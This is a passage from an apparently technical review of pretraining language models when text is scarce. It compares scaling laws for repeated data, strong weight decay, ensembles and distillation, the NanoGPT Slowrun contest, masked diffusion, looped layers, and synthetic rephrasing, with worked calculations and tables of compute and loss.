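L = E + A/N^α + B/(U + ηT′)^β.

The value of a derived token relative to a fresh one is

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*)), with r = T′/U,

R* = K × (U/N)^ρ × N^σ.

For repetition, r is again the number of extra passes. The first repeats are worth almost as much as fresh text, since η is close to 1 when r is small. As r grows, ηT′ levels off at R* × U, so repetition can add at most R* times as much as the real text.

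To fit the law, the researchers trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, with up to 120 billion derived tokens. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay, and the project used more than 250,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. They fitted a separate ceiling for paraphrased text. Training on paraphrases beat repetition only for small models with little text.

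For repetition, the fitted constants are ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. A model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter has

ln R* = 10.93 − 0.42 × ln 20 − 0.41 × ln(6 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.38,

so R* is about 4.0. The table gives the same calculation for three sizes.

| Parameters | Real text (tokens) | R* | Most effective tokens possible | Passes to get 90% of R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
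| 30 million | 0.6 billion | 13.6 | 8.8 billion | 32 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 | 60 billion | 10 |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 2.1 | 184 billion | 6 |

Qin and colleagues plot the last of these quantities and conclude that four passes are right only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained near 20 tokens per parameter. Their published constants give nearly six passes at that size, and don't give four until about 9 billion parameters. Rounding error is too small to explain the difference, so the figures for large models are rough even if the law is right.

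### Three regimes

By the law's constants, a 600-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.71 after one pass over 12 billion tokens. Repeating those tokens without limit would lower the loss to 2.36, while training on unlimited fresh text would lower it to 2.02.

More passes over the same text can lower the loss from 2.71 to 2.36, so training in this range is compute-bound. At 2.36 it becomes data-bound, and only more real text lowers the loss further. At 2.02 it is model-bound, and only a larger model would help. The compute-bound range narrows quickly with scale. For a 3-billion-parameter model with 60 billion tokens, unlimited repetition would lower the loss by only 0.13.

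Qin and colleagues also measured how the loss of their 30-million-parameter model varied with compute and fresh text, and traced which changes in the two reduced it fastest. When the model has little of either, loss falls fastest with mostly more compute. After that, it falls fastest when both increase in equal proportion, and finally when fresh text is added. The law predicts nearly the same sequence, and the pattern was similar at 370 million parameters.

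They call this path a Pareto frontier. It shows what to add next when both compute and text are available, so a developer who can buy more compute but not more text would have to leave the path. In this reference, the Pareto frontier for a model of fixed size is instead one of the lines of equal loss that the path crosses.

### The price of saving text by repetition

The law also gives the compute needed to reach the same loss with less text. The next table keeps the model size fixed and starts from one pass at 20 tokens per parameter. It accounts for the rise in R* when there is less text.

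| Text used | 30 million parameters | 600 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.01× | 1.05× | 1.12× |
| A quarter | 1.05× | 1.22× | 1.8× |
| An eighth | 1.11× | 1.7× | Impossible |

At these sizes, repetition is a much better way to reduce the amount of text needed than making the model larger, which by the earlier calculation takes 1.26 times the compute to halve the text and 4.3 times to quarter it. The first reduction from repetition takes almost no extra compute. Each further reduction takes more compute than the last, as Knoche expects.

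If the ceiling keeps falling at the fitted rate, repetition will stop being a low-compute way to save text in large models. Above about 36 billion parameters, no amount of repetition would let a model trained on half the text match one trained once on all of it. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 15 trillion tokens, like the smallest Llama 3, R* would be 0.2, so endless repetition would be worth at most a fifth more text. Leading developers would then need fresh text or some other way of using compute to save text.

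### How far to trust the falling ceiling

The model in that example is 13 times the size of the largest one in the experiments, and its fresh corpus is 500 times the size of the largest one tested. Even within the experimental range, the law's predictions for runs with repeated data are typically off by about 3.5% of the loss. When the researchers fitted the law only to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, its error on larger models was about 8%. It did clearly better than a constant R* in their comparison, but its errors are still larger than the differences that matter here, which are often 1% or less.

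The rate of decline also depends on which runs the fit includes. Qin and colleagues dropped the 15 worst-fitting of their 356 runs. Including them changes σ from −0.41 to −0.63, so a model ten times larger, at the same tokens per parameter, has a ceiling 4.3 times lower instead of 2.6.

The largest available comparison suggests that the law is too pessimistic. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens, the constants give an R* of 2.4. Its loss should have been 1 to 2% above that of the model trained on fresh text, depending on whose single-pass constants one uses, but the measured gap was 0.5%. This is only one comparison, and the two studies used different text.

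There is also something odd in the formula. Because ρ and σ are almost equal, the model size nearly cancels out:

R* ≈ 56,000 × U^(−0.42) × N^0.01.

The maximum number of useful passes over the training text falls as models grow only because larger models usually get more text. Making a model ten times larger without adding text should leave this maximum practically unchanged, while training the same model on more text should lower it. Other experiments contradict both predictions.

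### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every processed token at full value and then add a separate penalty for repetition:

L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β + P × r × (N/U).

Here T = U × (1 + r), and P measures how prone a training recipe is to overfitting. The penalty grows with each extra pass and with the number of parameters per real token. With one pass, r is zero and the law reduces to the usual one. As r grows, the penalty eventually outweighs the benefit of more training, so loss can rise.

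The experiments covered models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 passes. The penalty law explained 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for a constant-ceiling law. A more flexible penalty, P × r^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ, explained over 99%. The fitted exponent δ was about 1.7, so each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

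Chai and Xiong compared this kind of law with Qin and colleagues' on 175 of their own runs. A law with an added penalty had a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for the discount law. Of the 80 repeated runs they could check, 21 had a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. A discount law cannot predict this, because the lowest value it can give a repeated token is zero. However, Chai and Xiong's runs used no weight decay, which made overfitting more likely. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay for each setting, and a law without a penalty may describe such training better.

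### Where the two laws give different advice

The table compares the number of useful passes under the discount law of Qin and colleagues and the flexible penalty law of Lovelace and colleagues, using each paper's published constants. It lists the number of passes needed to reach 90% of the ceiling under the discount law, and the number that gives the lowest loss at ordinary weight decay under the penalty law.

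| Parameters | Real text (tokens) | Discount law | Penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.6 billion | 32 | 37 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 10 | 10 |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 6 | 5 |
| 6 billion | 12 billion | 10 | 3 |
| 600 million | 120 billion | 4 to 5 | 16 |

Although the two laws work differently, their predictions agree closely as long as text and model size grow together. They diverge when only one grows. Under the discount law, a model ten times larger can be trained on the same 12 billion tokens just as many times, while under the penalty law its training should stop after about three passes. Giving the 600-million-parameter model ten times as much text cuts the number of useful passes by more than half under one law and raises it by more than half under the other.

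Experiments with a fixed amount of text favour the penalty law. With one billion tokens, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) repeated 100 million tokens of mathematical text, mixed with some general web text. A 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes did better in all twelve paired runs, with a loss about 0.5 lower and half the compute.

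Repetition also seems safer when a model processes more text per parameter, as the penalty law predicts. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens were worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones after four to five passes in models that processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models that processed 300. Model size made hardly any difference. Qin and colleagues report the opposite trend with tokens per parameter, but they estimated the value of each repeat from a fitted curve, where small errors in loss become large errors in value. Chai and Xiong compared repeated runs directly with measured single-pass runs.

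Both laws may be wrong when text and model size grow together, which is the most relevant case for leading developers. At 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, both predict that the number of useful passes falls about fivefold between 23 million and 1.2 billion parameters. But Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes over web text stayed at about four across that range. Li and colleagues repeated specialised text within a larger mixture, at over 100 tokens per parameter, and found that the best number rose slightly with model size. So there is little reason yet to expect repetition to become useless at large scale, though all of these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

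The choice of law also affects how to spend a fixed compute budget. For 500 million tokens of text and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the discount law's constants give an optimum of about 400 million parameters and some 17 passes over the text, while Lovelace and colleagues' law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained the 2.2-billion-parameter model and two smaller ones chosen using older laws.

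| Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The largest model performed clearly best. This is not quite a fair test of the discount law, because all three runs used ordinary weight decay. But even for strong weight decay, which reduces overfitting, the penalty law's predicted optimum at a slightly larger budget was 2.5 billion parameters and four passes, and that model performed better still.

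Muennighoff and colleagues gave the opposite advice, to add passes faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues attribute this to single-pass constants taken from another study. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass runs. Constants fitted to those runs explained 99% and reversed the advice.

One experiment at a much larger scale supported the older advice, however. With 25 billion tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations, Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model trained for about ten passes beat one with 37% more parameters trained for seven. The penalty law, refitted to their runs, predicts losses within 0.003 of each other, with the larger model's slightly lower. At that scale, the choice between a larger model and more passes may make little difference.

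## Regularisation, ensembles and other heavier training on fixed text

A model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it, which limits how much compute a developer can usefully put into plain repetition. Kim and colleagues looked for ways to keep improving a model when text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text and began with the standard approach of making more passes and enlarging the model. This soon stopped helping. Even with the number of passes and the learning rate tuned for each size, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, and the best loss was 3.75.

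### Stronger weight decay

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages memorisation. The simplest kind is the weight decay in AdamW, which multiplies each parameter by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. A parameter shrinks towards zero unless gradient updates keep restoring it. A pattern found throughout the text produces such updates at nearly every step, but a typo produces them only once per pass, so the typo's effect on the parameters fades more.

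The settings for the 1.4-billion-parameter model show how much difference the strength makes. Its peak learning rate was 0.001, and one pass over the text took about 800 steps. With the usual λ of 0.1, about 92% of an update survives until the model meets the same passage again. With λ = 3.2, about 8% survives. The stronger decay therefore removes most of what the model learned from one passage alone and keeps what many passages have in common. (The learning rate falls during training, so the erasing slows down towards the end.)

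Kim and colleagues found that a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times standard practice, worked best for this model. The best values for smaller models were lower, at 0.8 for 150 million parameters and 1.6 for 300 million. The researchers tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together at each size. When they reused the smallest model's weight decay for the larger ones, loss no longer fell steadily with size.

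With full tuning, larger models were always better, and the losses followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. Doubling the model roughly halves the gap to 3.43, a much faster improvement than in single-pass training, where the exponent is about 0.34. But by this formula the 1.4-billion-parameter model is already within 0.04 of the limit, so there is little left to gain from size.

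Researchers usually compare training recipes at equal compute. Kim and colleagues instead compare the losses that recipes would approach with unlimited compute, which makes sense if text is the only scarce resource. Nobody can measure such a limit, so they estimate it with a formula whose three constants are fitted to four models. Refitting with different random seeds changed the estimate by up to 0.02, and they advise taking their limits "with a grain of salt".

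### Averaging separately trained models

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. To predict the next token, the developer runs all the models and averages their predictions.

Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, or 1.20 on average. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. If both models had given 0.5, averaging would have changed nothing. An ensemble's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members, and its advantage comes from disagreement between them.

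An ensemble can beat one larger model because part of a model's error on scarce text depends on its starting weights and the order of the text. Averaging the outputs of separately trained models partly cancels these accidental errors, but a larger model has only one set of them. If this is right, the loss that adding models can remove should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/K for K models, and it does. A single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.71, and the estimated limit for infinitely many was 3.27, a gap of 0.44. With eight models, the gap should shrink to about 0.055, giving a loss of about 3.325, and the ensemble of eight reached 3.32.

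Kim and colleagues also cite Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation that text often contains several clues to the same answer, any of which is enough. A single model tends to learn one clue and then gains little from learning the others, while separately trained models learn different ones by chance. Training the models separately seems to be essential, because when Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly, as parts of one network, the result was only 0.02 better than a single model.

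A large ensemble works best when each member overfits more than the best single model does. Its members make twice as many passes over the data with, in most cases, half the weight decay. At 300 million parameters, this raises a single model's loss from 3.57 to 3.71 but lowers the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27, where the limit is the loss it approaches as members are added. Members also have to be large enough. Even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would do worse than one very large model, whereas three 300-million-parameter models already beat it.

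*Scaling Theory for SlowRunning* (ICML 2026) supports this with a simplified, mathematically solvable model of training. Overfitting builds up in this model because the gradients on later passes are correlated with those on earlier passes. The paper's language model experiments show that when extra training eventually raises the loss, adding ensemble members can be better than widening the model for the same compute.

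Combining both methods gives an estimated limit of 3.17 as the number and size of the models approach infinity. The table lists how much more text the standard recipe would need to match each result.

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Equivalent increase in text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model of 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09× | Trained |
| Strong weight decay, limit of model size | 2.29× | Extrapolated |
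| Ensemble of five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75× | Trained |
| Ensemble, limit of model size and number of models | 5.17× | Extrapolated twice |

The safer figure to quote is 3.75. Kim and colleagues repeated the exercise with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that loss fell with more text at nearly the same rate under every recipe, which suggests that the savings would persist with larger datasets. But their datasets spanned only an eightfold range, and leading developers train on about ten thousand times as much text as the largest of them.

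### The compute bill

Training K models for E passes each takes

C ≈ K × E × 6 × N × U,

or K × E times the compute of one single-pass run of the same size. If the five large models made 16 passes each, double the number that suited a single model, the ensemble took 80 single-pass runs' worth of compute, about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations.

The standard recipe would have needed 750 million tokens to do as well. Training its best model, which had 600 million parameters, for four to eight passes over that text would take 1.1 to 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The ensemble therefore needs almost three quarters less text but six to twelve times as much total compute. Running it also takes five times as much compute as running one of its members. Knoche expects this kind of trade-off.

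One of Kim and colleagues' experiments seems to save both data and compute. They further trained Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text. Four copies, each making four passes over 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.4% on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The four copies processed about 64 billion tokens in total, slightly fewer than the single copy.

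Kim and colleagues report this as a 17.5-fold data saving, but the baseline was weak. The run on 73 billion tokens used batches eight times as large as the ensemble's, a setting copied from earlier work. On the 4-billion-token set, smaller batches alone raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5%, and they might have improved the 73-billion-token run a good deal too.

In this setting the developer doesn't have to run four models. Averaging the four models' parameters into one model gave 41.0%, slightly better than averaging their predictions. This probably works because all four copies start from the same trained model and stay close to it. When Kim and colleagues averaged the parameters of models trained from scratch, the resulting models scored close to chance.

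### Distilling the ensemble into one model

Distillation can remove the extra compute needed to run an ensemble. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate 10 billion tokens of text, then trained a single model of the same size as each of them on nine parts generated text to one part real text. The new model had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained the ordinary way. It kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

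The next table gives training compute, including the compute used to generate text, in units of one pass of a 300-million-parameter model over the real text.

| Recipe | Training compute | Parameters used per token when running | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with strong weight decay | 16 | 300 million | 3.57 |
| Ensemble of eight | 256 | 2.4 billion | 3.32 |
| Student of the eight | about 430 | 300 million | 3.36 |
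| Student of a single model | about 110 | 300 million | 3.43 |

Distillation adds about 70% to the ensemble's training compute, nearly all of it for training the student on 33 billion tokens. The student takes an eighth as much compute to run as the ensemble, so the savings offset the extra training compute after about 16 billion tokens of use, which a popular model would reach quickly.

The last row is surprising because the student is the same size as its teacher, and the teacher learned only from the real text. Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that the student combines what the teacher learned with what its own new starting weights lead it to learn, so it behaves like a small ensemble. The mixture has to include real text. A student trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07, far worse than its teacher's 3.71. Because the teacher had been tuned for use in an ensemble, the fairer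 baseline for the student trained on the mixture is 3.57, which makes its gain 0.14. An ensemble of three ordinary models would match that student with less than half the training compute, but would take three times as much compute to run.

### The Slowrun contest

In February 2026, the research group Q Labs turned this problem into a public contest called *NanoGPT Slowrun*. Contestants train on 100 million tokens of web text and try to get the lowest loss on unseen text. The unlimited track allows up to 64 H100 chips for a week, about 100,000 times the compute of one ordinary pass. Other tracks allow eight chips for a limited time.

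The contest converts losses into the amount of text saved using a reference curve from nanochat, the open training recipe mentioned earlier. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the curve, which covers 100 million to 2 billion tokens. The table applies it to the records as of early May 2026.

| Track | H100-hours | Lowest loss | Text nanochat would need, relative to 100 million tokens |
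|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 3.332 | 4.4× |
| One hour | 8 | 3.195 | 6.1× |
| Two hours | 16 | 3.144 | 7.5× |
| Unlimited | 2,176 | 3.001 | 12.1× |

The returns diminish quickly. An eightfold increase in compute, from 2 to 16 chip-hours, raised the multiplier by 70%, while the next 136-fold increase raised it by only about 60%.

The methods in the unlimited track largely follow Kim and colleagues. The first entry was a single 2.7-billion-parameter model trained with a weight decay of 1.6 and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. It had a loss of 3.402, and averaging the outputs of eight such models lowered the loss to 3.264. Contestants then trained each model partly to imitate the previous one, ran some layers several times, and averaged the models' probabilities instead of the raw scores used to compute them. The April record combined these methods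 with more models and several changes to the network.

Mandal and colleagues at Q Labs later reached 2.987, which corresponds to a multiplier of 12.9, the highest published figure for the contest's setting. They save compute by not training every ensemble member from scratch. In each run, the learning rate repeatedly drops to a low value, where the model settles, and then jumps back up, which pushes the model towards a different solution. Weight decay moves in the opposite direction to the learning rate. The software saves a copy of the model, called a snapshot, at the end of each cycle of two passes.

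After a few cycles, each new snapshot also learns from the predictions of the one before it, a step called chain distillation. These predictions give a probability for every possible next token, including the wrong tokens that were nearly right, while the real text gives only the token that came next. Without this step, loss after 256 passes was 3.028 instead of 3.003. Finally, a small set of held-out text is used to choose a weight for each snapshot. The best group of eight contained several snapshots that were mediocre on their own but compensated for the others' errors.

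The record used five parallel runs and 960 passes over the text in total. Counting only the passes, that is about 75 times the compute a model of the same size would use for a single pass over 12.9 times as much text. The model also ran a third of its layers five times for every token, and chain distillation needed predictions from the teacher. With both included, the record used roughly 230 times the compute, or more if the nanochat model was smaller.

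The multiplier also overstates the benefit of heavy training. Mandal and colleagues' model reached a loss of 3.802 after a single ordinary pass, and nanochat would need about 230 million tokens to match that. So a factor of 2.3 in the 12.9 comes from using a better or larger model than the reference, before any repetition. The remaining factor is about 5.6, close to Kim and colleagues' extrapolated limit.

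Still, the contest has improved the trade-off itself, as well as lowering loss by using more compute. In the one-hour track, contestants cut the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months, while the training time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes. That April run also beat the February ensemble of eight, with about a seventh of its compute. Mandal and colleagues needed only 56 passes to match an ensemble trained for 256. Their passes take more computation, so the compute saving is probably about 2.6-fold instead of 4.6-fold, but it required no extra text. Researchers had given this kind of training little attention until recently, and easy improvements were evidently still available.

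### Molecules, DNA and crystals

In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (November 2026) reported even larger reductions in the data needed outside ordinary language. They wrote molecules as strings of atoms and bonds, DNA as sequences of its four letters, and crystals as text files listing atom positions. For each, they added snapshots, repeated layers and chain distillation to an established model and recipe. To match their results, the established recipe would need up to 56 times as much data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals.

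As with optimisers, large multiples can come from small differences in loss. In one molecular run on 20 million tokens, the baseline, which already used well-tuned repetition, had a loss of 0.6095. Single snapshots levelled off near 0.600, and averaging 64 of them gave 0.5935, which is 2.6% below the baseline.

The models also did well on practical tests. After fine-tuning, the molecular model beat NovoMolGen, which was trained on about 350 times as much data, on all eight tasks in a standard set. The two models differ in more than their use of data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training recipe. But it makes it unlikely that the lower losses are a measurement artefact, and the results show that the methods do not depend on features specific to human language. The methods may be most useful in these fields, where each new data point can require a laboratory experiment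 or hours on a supercomputer.

### Learning from text with words hidden

An ordinary language model always predicts each token from the ones before it, so it faces the same problems on every pass over a text. A masked diffusion model generates text by starting with every position hidden and filling them in over several steps. In training, it predicts a random selection of hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The share hidden ranges from almost none to all, and the selection changes on each pass, so the same passage produces many different problems and is harder to memorise.

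Two groups claimed in 2025 that this makes diffusion models better when text is scarce. Ni and colleagues called the effect a crossover, because diffusion models start out behind and overtake ordinary ones as the passes add up. Prabhudesai and colleagues put the claim in a title, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*. (Autoregressive models are the ordinary kind.)

In a follow-up, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that with plentiful text and equal compute, the best diffusion model needs 2 to 5 times as much text as the best ordinary one. One likely reason is that it predicts only the hidden tokens, on average half of them, so it learns less from each pass. But a diffusion model can train on the same text for many more passes before overfitting. From more than 21,000 training runs, the researchers estimated that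 this number of passes grows as U^0.39/N^0.55, where U is the number of unique tokens and N is the number of parameters. For a 10-billion-parameter model with a trillion tokens, the formula gives about 1,100 passes.

That number is not a sound basis for planning, because it implies processing over a quadrillion tokens, while the paper's single-pass experiments stopped at about 260 billion. Processing that many tokens would also take about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 1,100 times as many as one pass.

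In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out a more basic problem in the comparison with ordinary models. Both 2025 studies used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout, far below what Kim and colleagues had found best for ordinary models. Xu, Wu and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens, with weak and strong weight decay. The table gives the losses at 257 million parameters.

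| Training method | Weight decay of 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Masked diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With weak weight decay, the diffusion model had a much lower loss than the ordinary model, as the earlier groups had found. Strong decay helped both, but it helped the ordinary model so much more that the gap vanished. The same happened at 140 and 664 million parameters. Most of diffusion's claimed advantage therefore came from a poorly regularised baseline. The ordinary model isn't necessarily better, because the diffusion model's reported loss is an upper bound on its true loss and the researchers chose the strong decay to suit the ordinary model.

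Hiding words seems to have a separate benefit. Xu and colleagues kept next-word prediction and added a second training task, predicting the next word when some of the earlier words are hidden. On top of strong weight decay, this lowered the loss in all five paired runs at each of five model sizes. The gain rose from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion, where loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. The method also helped on computer code, with settings tuned only on web text. They argue that a model can memorise a passage by relying on details peculiar to it, such as a rare name, and that hiding words at random makes those details unreliable.

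They estimate that adding the extra task helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much real text. It roughly doubles the compute per pass, since the model processes each passage twice. Training on 1.3 times as much text for the same number of passes would take only 1.3 times the compute, so a developer who could get the extra text would do better to use it than to add the task.

### Running the same layers several times

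Looped models pass each token through some of their layers more than once, which adds computation without adding parameters. This is particularly attractive when text is scarce, because extra computation, unlike extra parameters, does not give a model more room to memorise.

Most of the evidence for looping concerns model size. Together AI found that a 770-million-parameter version of its looped design, Parcae, matched an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, so looping saved memory but did not reduce the amount of training text needed.

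In March 2026, contestants in Slowrun's one-hour track began looping (repeating) a few layers late in training, and over two records the loss fell from 3.295 to 3.278. On the nanochat curve, this is equivalent to training on roughly 4% more text, though part of the drop came from a change to the learning-rate schedule. Looping contributed more in Satheesh and colleagues' molecular models. When they removed one component at a time, looping and snapshots accounted for most of the gain. Looping mattered more as the dataset grew, while chain distillation helped most with the smallest datasets.

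The looped molecular model has 12 distinct blocks of layers but runs 32 per token, so each pass takes about 2.7 times as much compute as it would without looping. This may be a good use of compute for a developer short of data, particularly if the benefit of looping keeps growing with more data while the benefit of other methods shrinks. So far the evidence for that trend comes from molecules, and nobody has shown that it holds for large collections of human text.

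## Rewriting real text into more training text

Repetition, ensembles and looped layers all train a model on the same wording again. A developer can also have a language model rewrite the real text, and train on both the original and the rewrites. Unlike data from cellular automata, the rewrites cover the same subjects as the human writing they come from. But generating them takes compute, and the model that writes them may have been trained on far more text than the developer claims to be using.

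### Why a new version can teach more than a repeat

Rewriting a text can help a model learn more from it, because models don't extract everything a text contains. For example, a model trained on "A is B" often cannot work out that B is A. A new version that states the fact in the other order teaches the model something it missed, although a careful reader would have learned it from the original. Rewriting adds no new observations, so if the rewriter learned only from the same collection, its output can't contain any information about the world that the collection lacks.

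New wording also makes memorisation harder, because typos and chance phrasings change from one version to the next while the facts stay the same.

Ordinary training also misses connections between documents. A research paper and the code that implements it may both be in the collection, but the model usually reads them separately and never has to predict one from the other. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use synthetic text to address this problem. They attribute it to a weakness of the transformer, and suggest that a network that made such connections by itself would not need the synthetic text.

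### Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining

The method has four steps.

1. Pair similar documents. An embedding model turns each document into 1,024 numbers that represent its content. The software finds each document's 200 nearest neighbours, keeps the pairs above a similarity threshold, and drops any pair that shares a run of 13 tokens, because near-copies would only teach copying.
2. Train a synthesiser. The researchers take a language model that they have already trained on the collection and fine-tune it to write the second document of each pair from the first. One document can have many partners, so the synthesiser learns to produce varied results.
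3. Generate new text. The synthesiser receives real documents chosen at random and writes a related document for each.
4. Train a new model from scratch on a mixture of real and synthetic documents.

The synthesiser gets no instructions about how to use the original. It turned a forum post reviewing coffee houses in San Diego into an essay about espresso machines and, on another attempt, into an article comparing the city's coffee scene with New York's.

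Yang and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter model at two scales. The baseline made 20 passes over the real text. A reference model trained on the same number of tokens, drawn from far more unique text. Accuracy is the average over six question-answering tests.

| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unique real text | 10 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
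| Synthetic text, used once | 75 billion | 125 billion |
| Passes over the real text | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Total processed tokens | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Baseline accuracy | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Gain from synthetic text | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Gain from more unique text | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |

The synthetic text therefore gave 42% of the gain from more real text in the smaller experiment and 48% in the larger one. The reference model had 20 times as much unique text in the smaller experiment but just under ten times as much in the larger one, because the researchers had only 482 billion unique tokens and used them about twice. To check that this repetition made little difference, they compared two passes over 200 billion tokens with one pass over 400 billion and found almost the same average accuracy.

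The result looks weaker when judged by loss. On a standard set of web text, synthetic documents reduced loss about half as much as the reference model did in the smaller experiment, but only about a sixth as much in the larger one. The 0.8-point gain in accuracy may also be partly noise, because the two nearly equivalent models in the check with 400 billion tokens differed by up to five points on individual tests.

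Among synthetic documents with checkable claims, about 23% contained a factual error in the smaller experiment and 13% in the larger, compared with under 3% of real documents. Doubling the synthetic text in the larger experiment to 250 billion tokens made the model worse on nearly every test.

### The compute behind the comparison

Yang and colleagues trained all three models on the same number of tokens in the final run, but their method also uses compute before that run. The table gives the estimated total compute for the smaller experiment.

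| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the model that becomes the synthesiser | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
| Embedding 10 billion tokens | 0.01 × 10²¹ |
| Fine-tuning the synthesiser | No figure given |
| Writing 75 billion tokens | 0.45 × 10²¹ |
| Training the final model | 3.6 × 10²¹ |

The total is at least 2.1 times the compute of the baseline. Counting operations also understates how much hardware time writing takes, because a model generates text one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. Writing the 75 billion tokens took 2,500 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, while the final training run took 11,000 hours on Google's v5p chips. A B200 is roughly five times as fast at its peak, so writing occupied about as much chip capacity as training. For the neighbour search in the larger experiment, the paper reports 155 million processor-hours, which may be a misprint because training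 took only 59,000 chip-hours.

Yang and colleagues also trained a 6-billion-parameter model on the same 10 billion real tokens, without synthetic text. It took twice the baseline's compute and scored 2.7 points higher, a slightly larger gain than the smaller model got from synthetic documents. A developer with limited compute could do about as well by doubling the model's size as by adding synthetic documents, although the larger model would also take twice as much compute to run.

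Knoche uses this method as an example of substituting compute for data, which seems fair. It used a twentieth of the text and at least twice the compute of the model trained on 200 billion fresh tokens, and still produced a worse model.

### Paraphrasing the web

Paraphrasing is simpler because an existing model can do it without learning to connect documents. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach for pretraining. They had an off-the-shelf model rewrite web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, then trained on both the originals and the rewrites. According to Qin and colleagues, this made training about three times faster.

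Later studies reported larger gains. The company DatologyAI extended the method to trillions of tokens in *BeyondWeb* (2025), whose synthetic data Yang and colleagues describe as up to seven times as effective as real data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that a mixture with about 30% rephrased text sped up training five to ten times, according to Qin and colleagues.

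These speed-ups are measured in processed tokens, so they do not show how much less real text a developer needs. Some of the gain may also come from style. Maini and colleagues attribute part of their gain to rewritten text that resembles the tests, and part to the poor quality of the original pages.

Rewriting could rescue some of the text that strict filters discard, if the problem is poor quality. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter rewriter by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for writing clearly and for keeping the meaning, structure and length of the original. The rewriter processed 72 billion tokens of web text, and the best tenth of its output was combined with the best tenth of the original pages. Models trained on this mix had average scores on 22 tests that were 3.7 to 14.5% higher than those of models trained on original pages alone. Nearly two thirds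 of the rewritten text that passed the filter came from pages that had originally failed it.

### Paraphrases compared with repeats

Qin and colleagues compared paraphrasing with repetition. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite each document in up to 16 versions, as questions, lists of frequently asked questions, tables, and mathematical or encyclopaedic text. They fitted their scaling law separately to the paraphrasing runs, which gave ln K = 30.50, ρ = −1.52 and σ = −1.30. The table shows the ceiling R* calculated from these constants at 20 real tokens per parameter. R* is the most that derived text can add, as a multiple of the real text.

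| Parameters | Ceiling for paraphrases | Ceiling for repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 35 | 14 |
| 100 million | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| 600 million | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 billion (extrapolated) | 0.09 | 2.1 |

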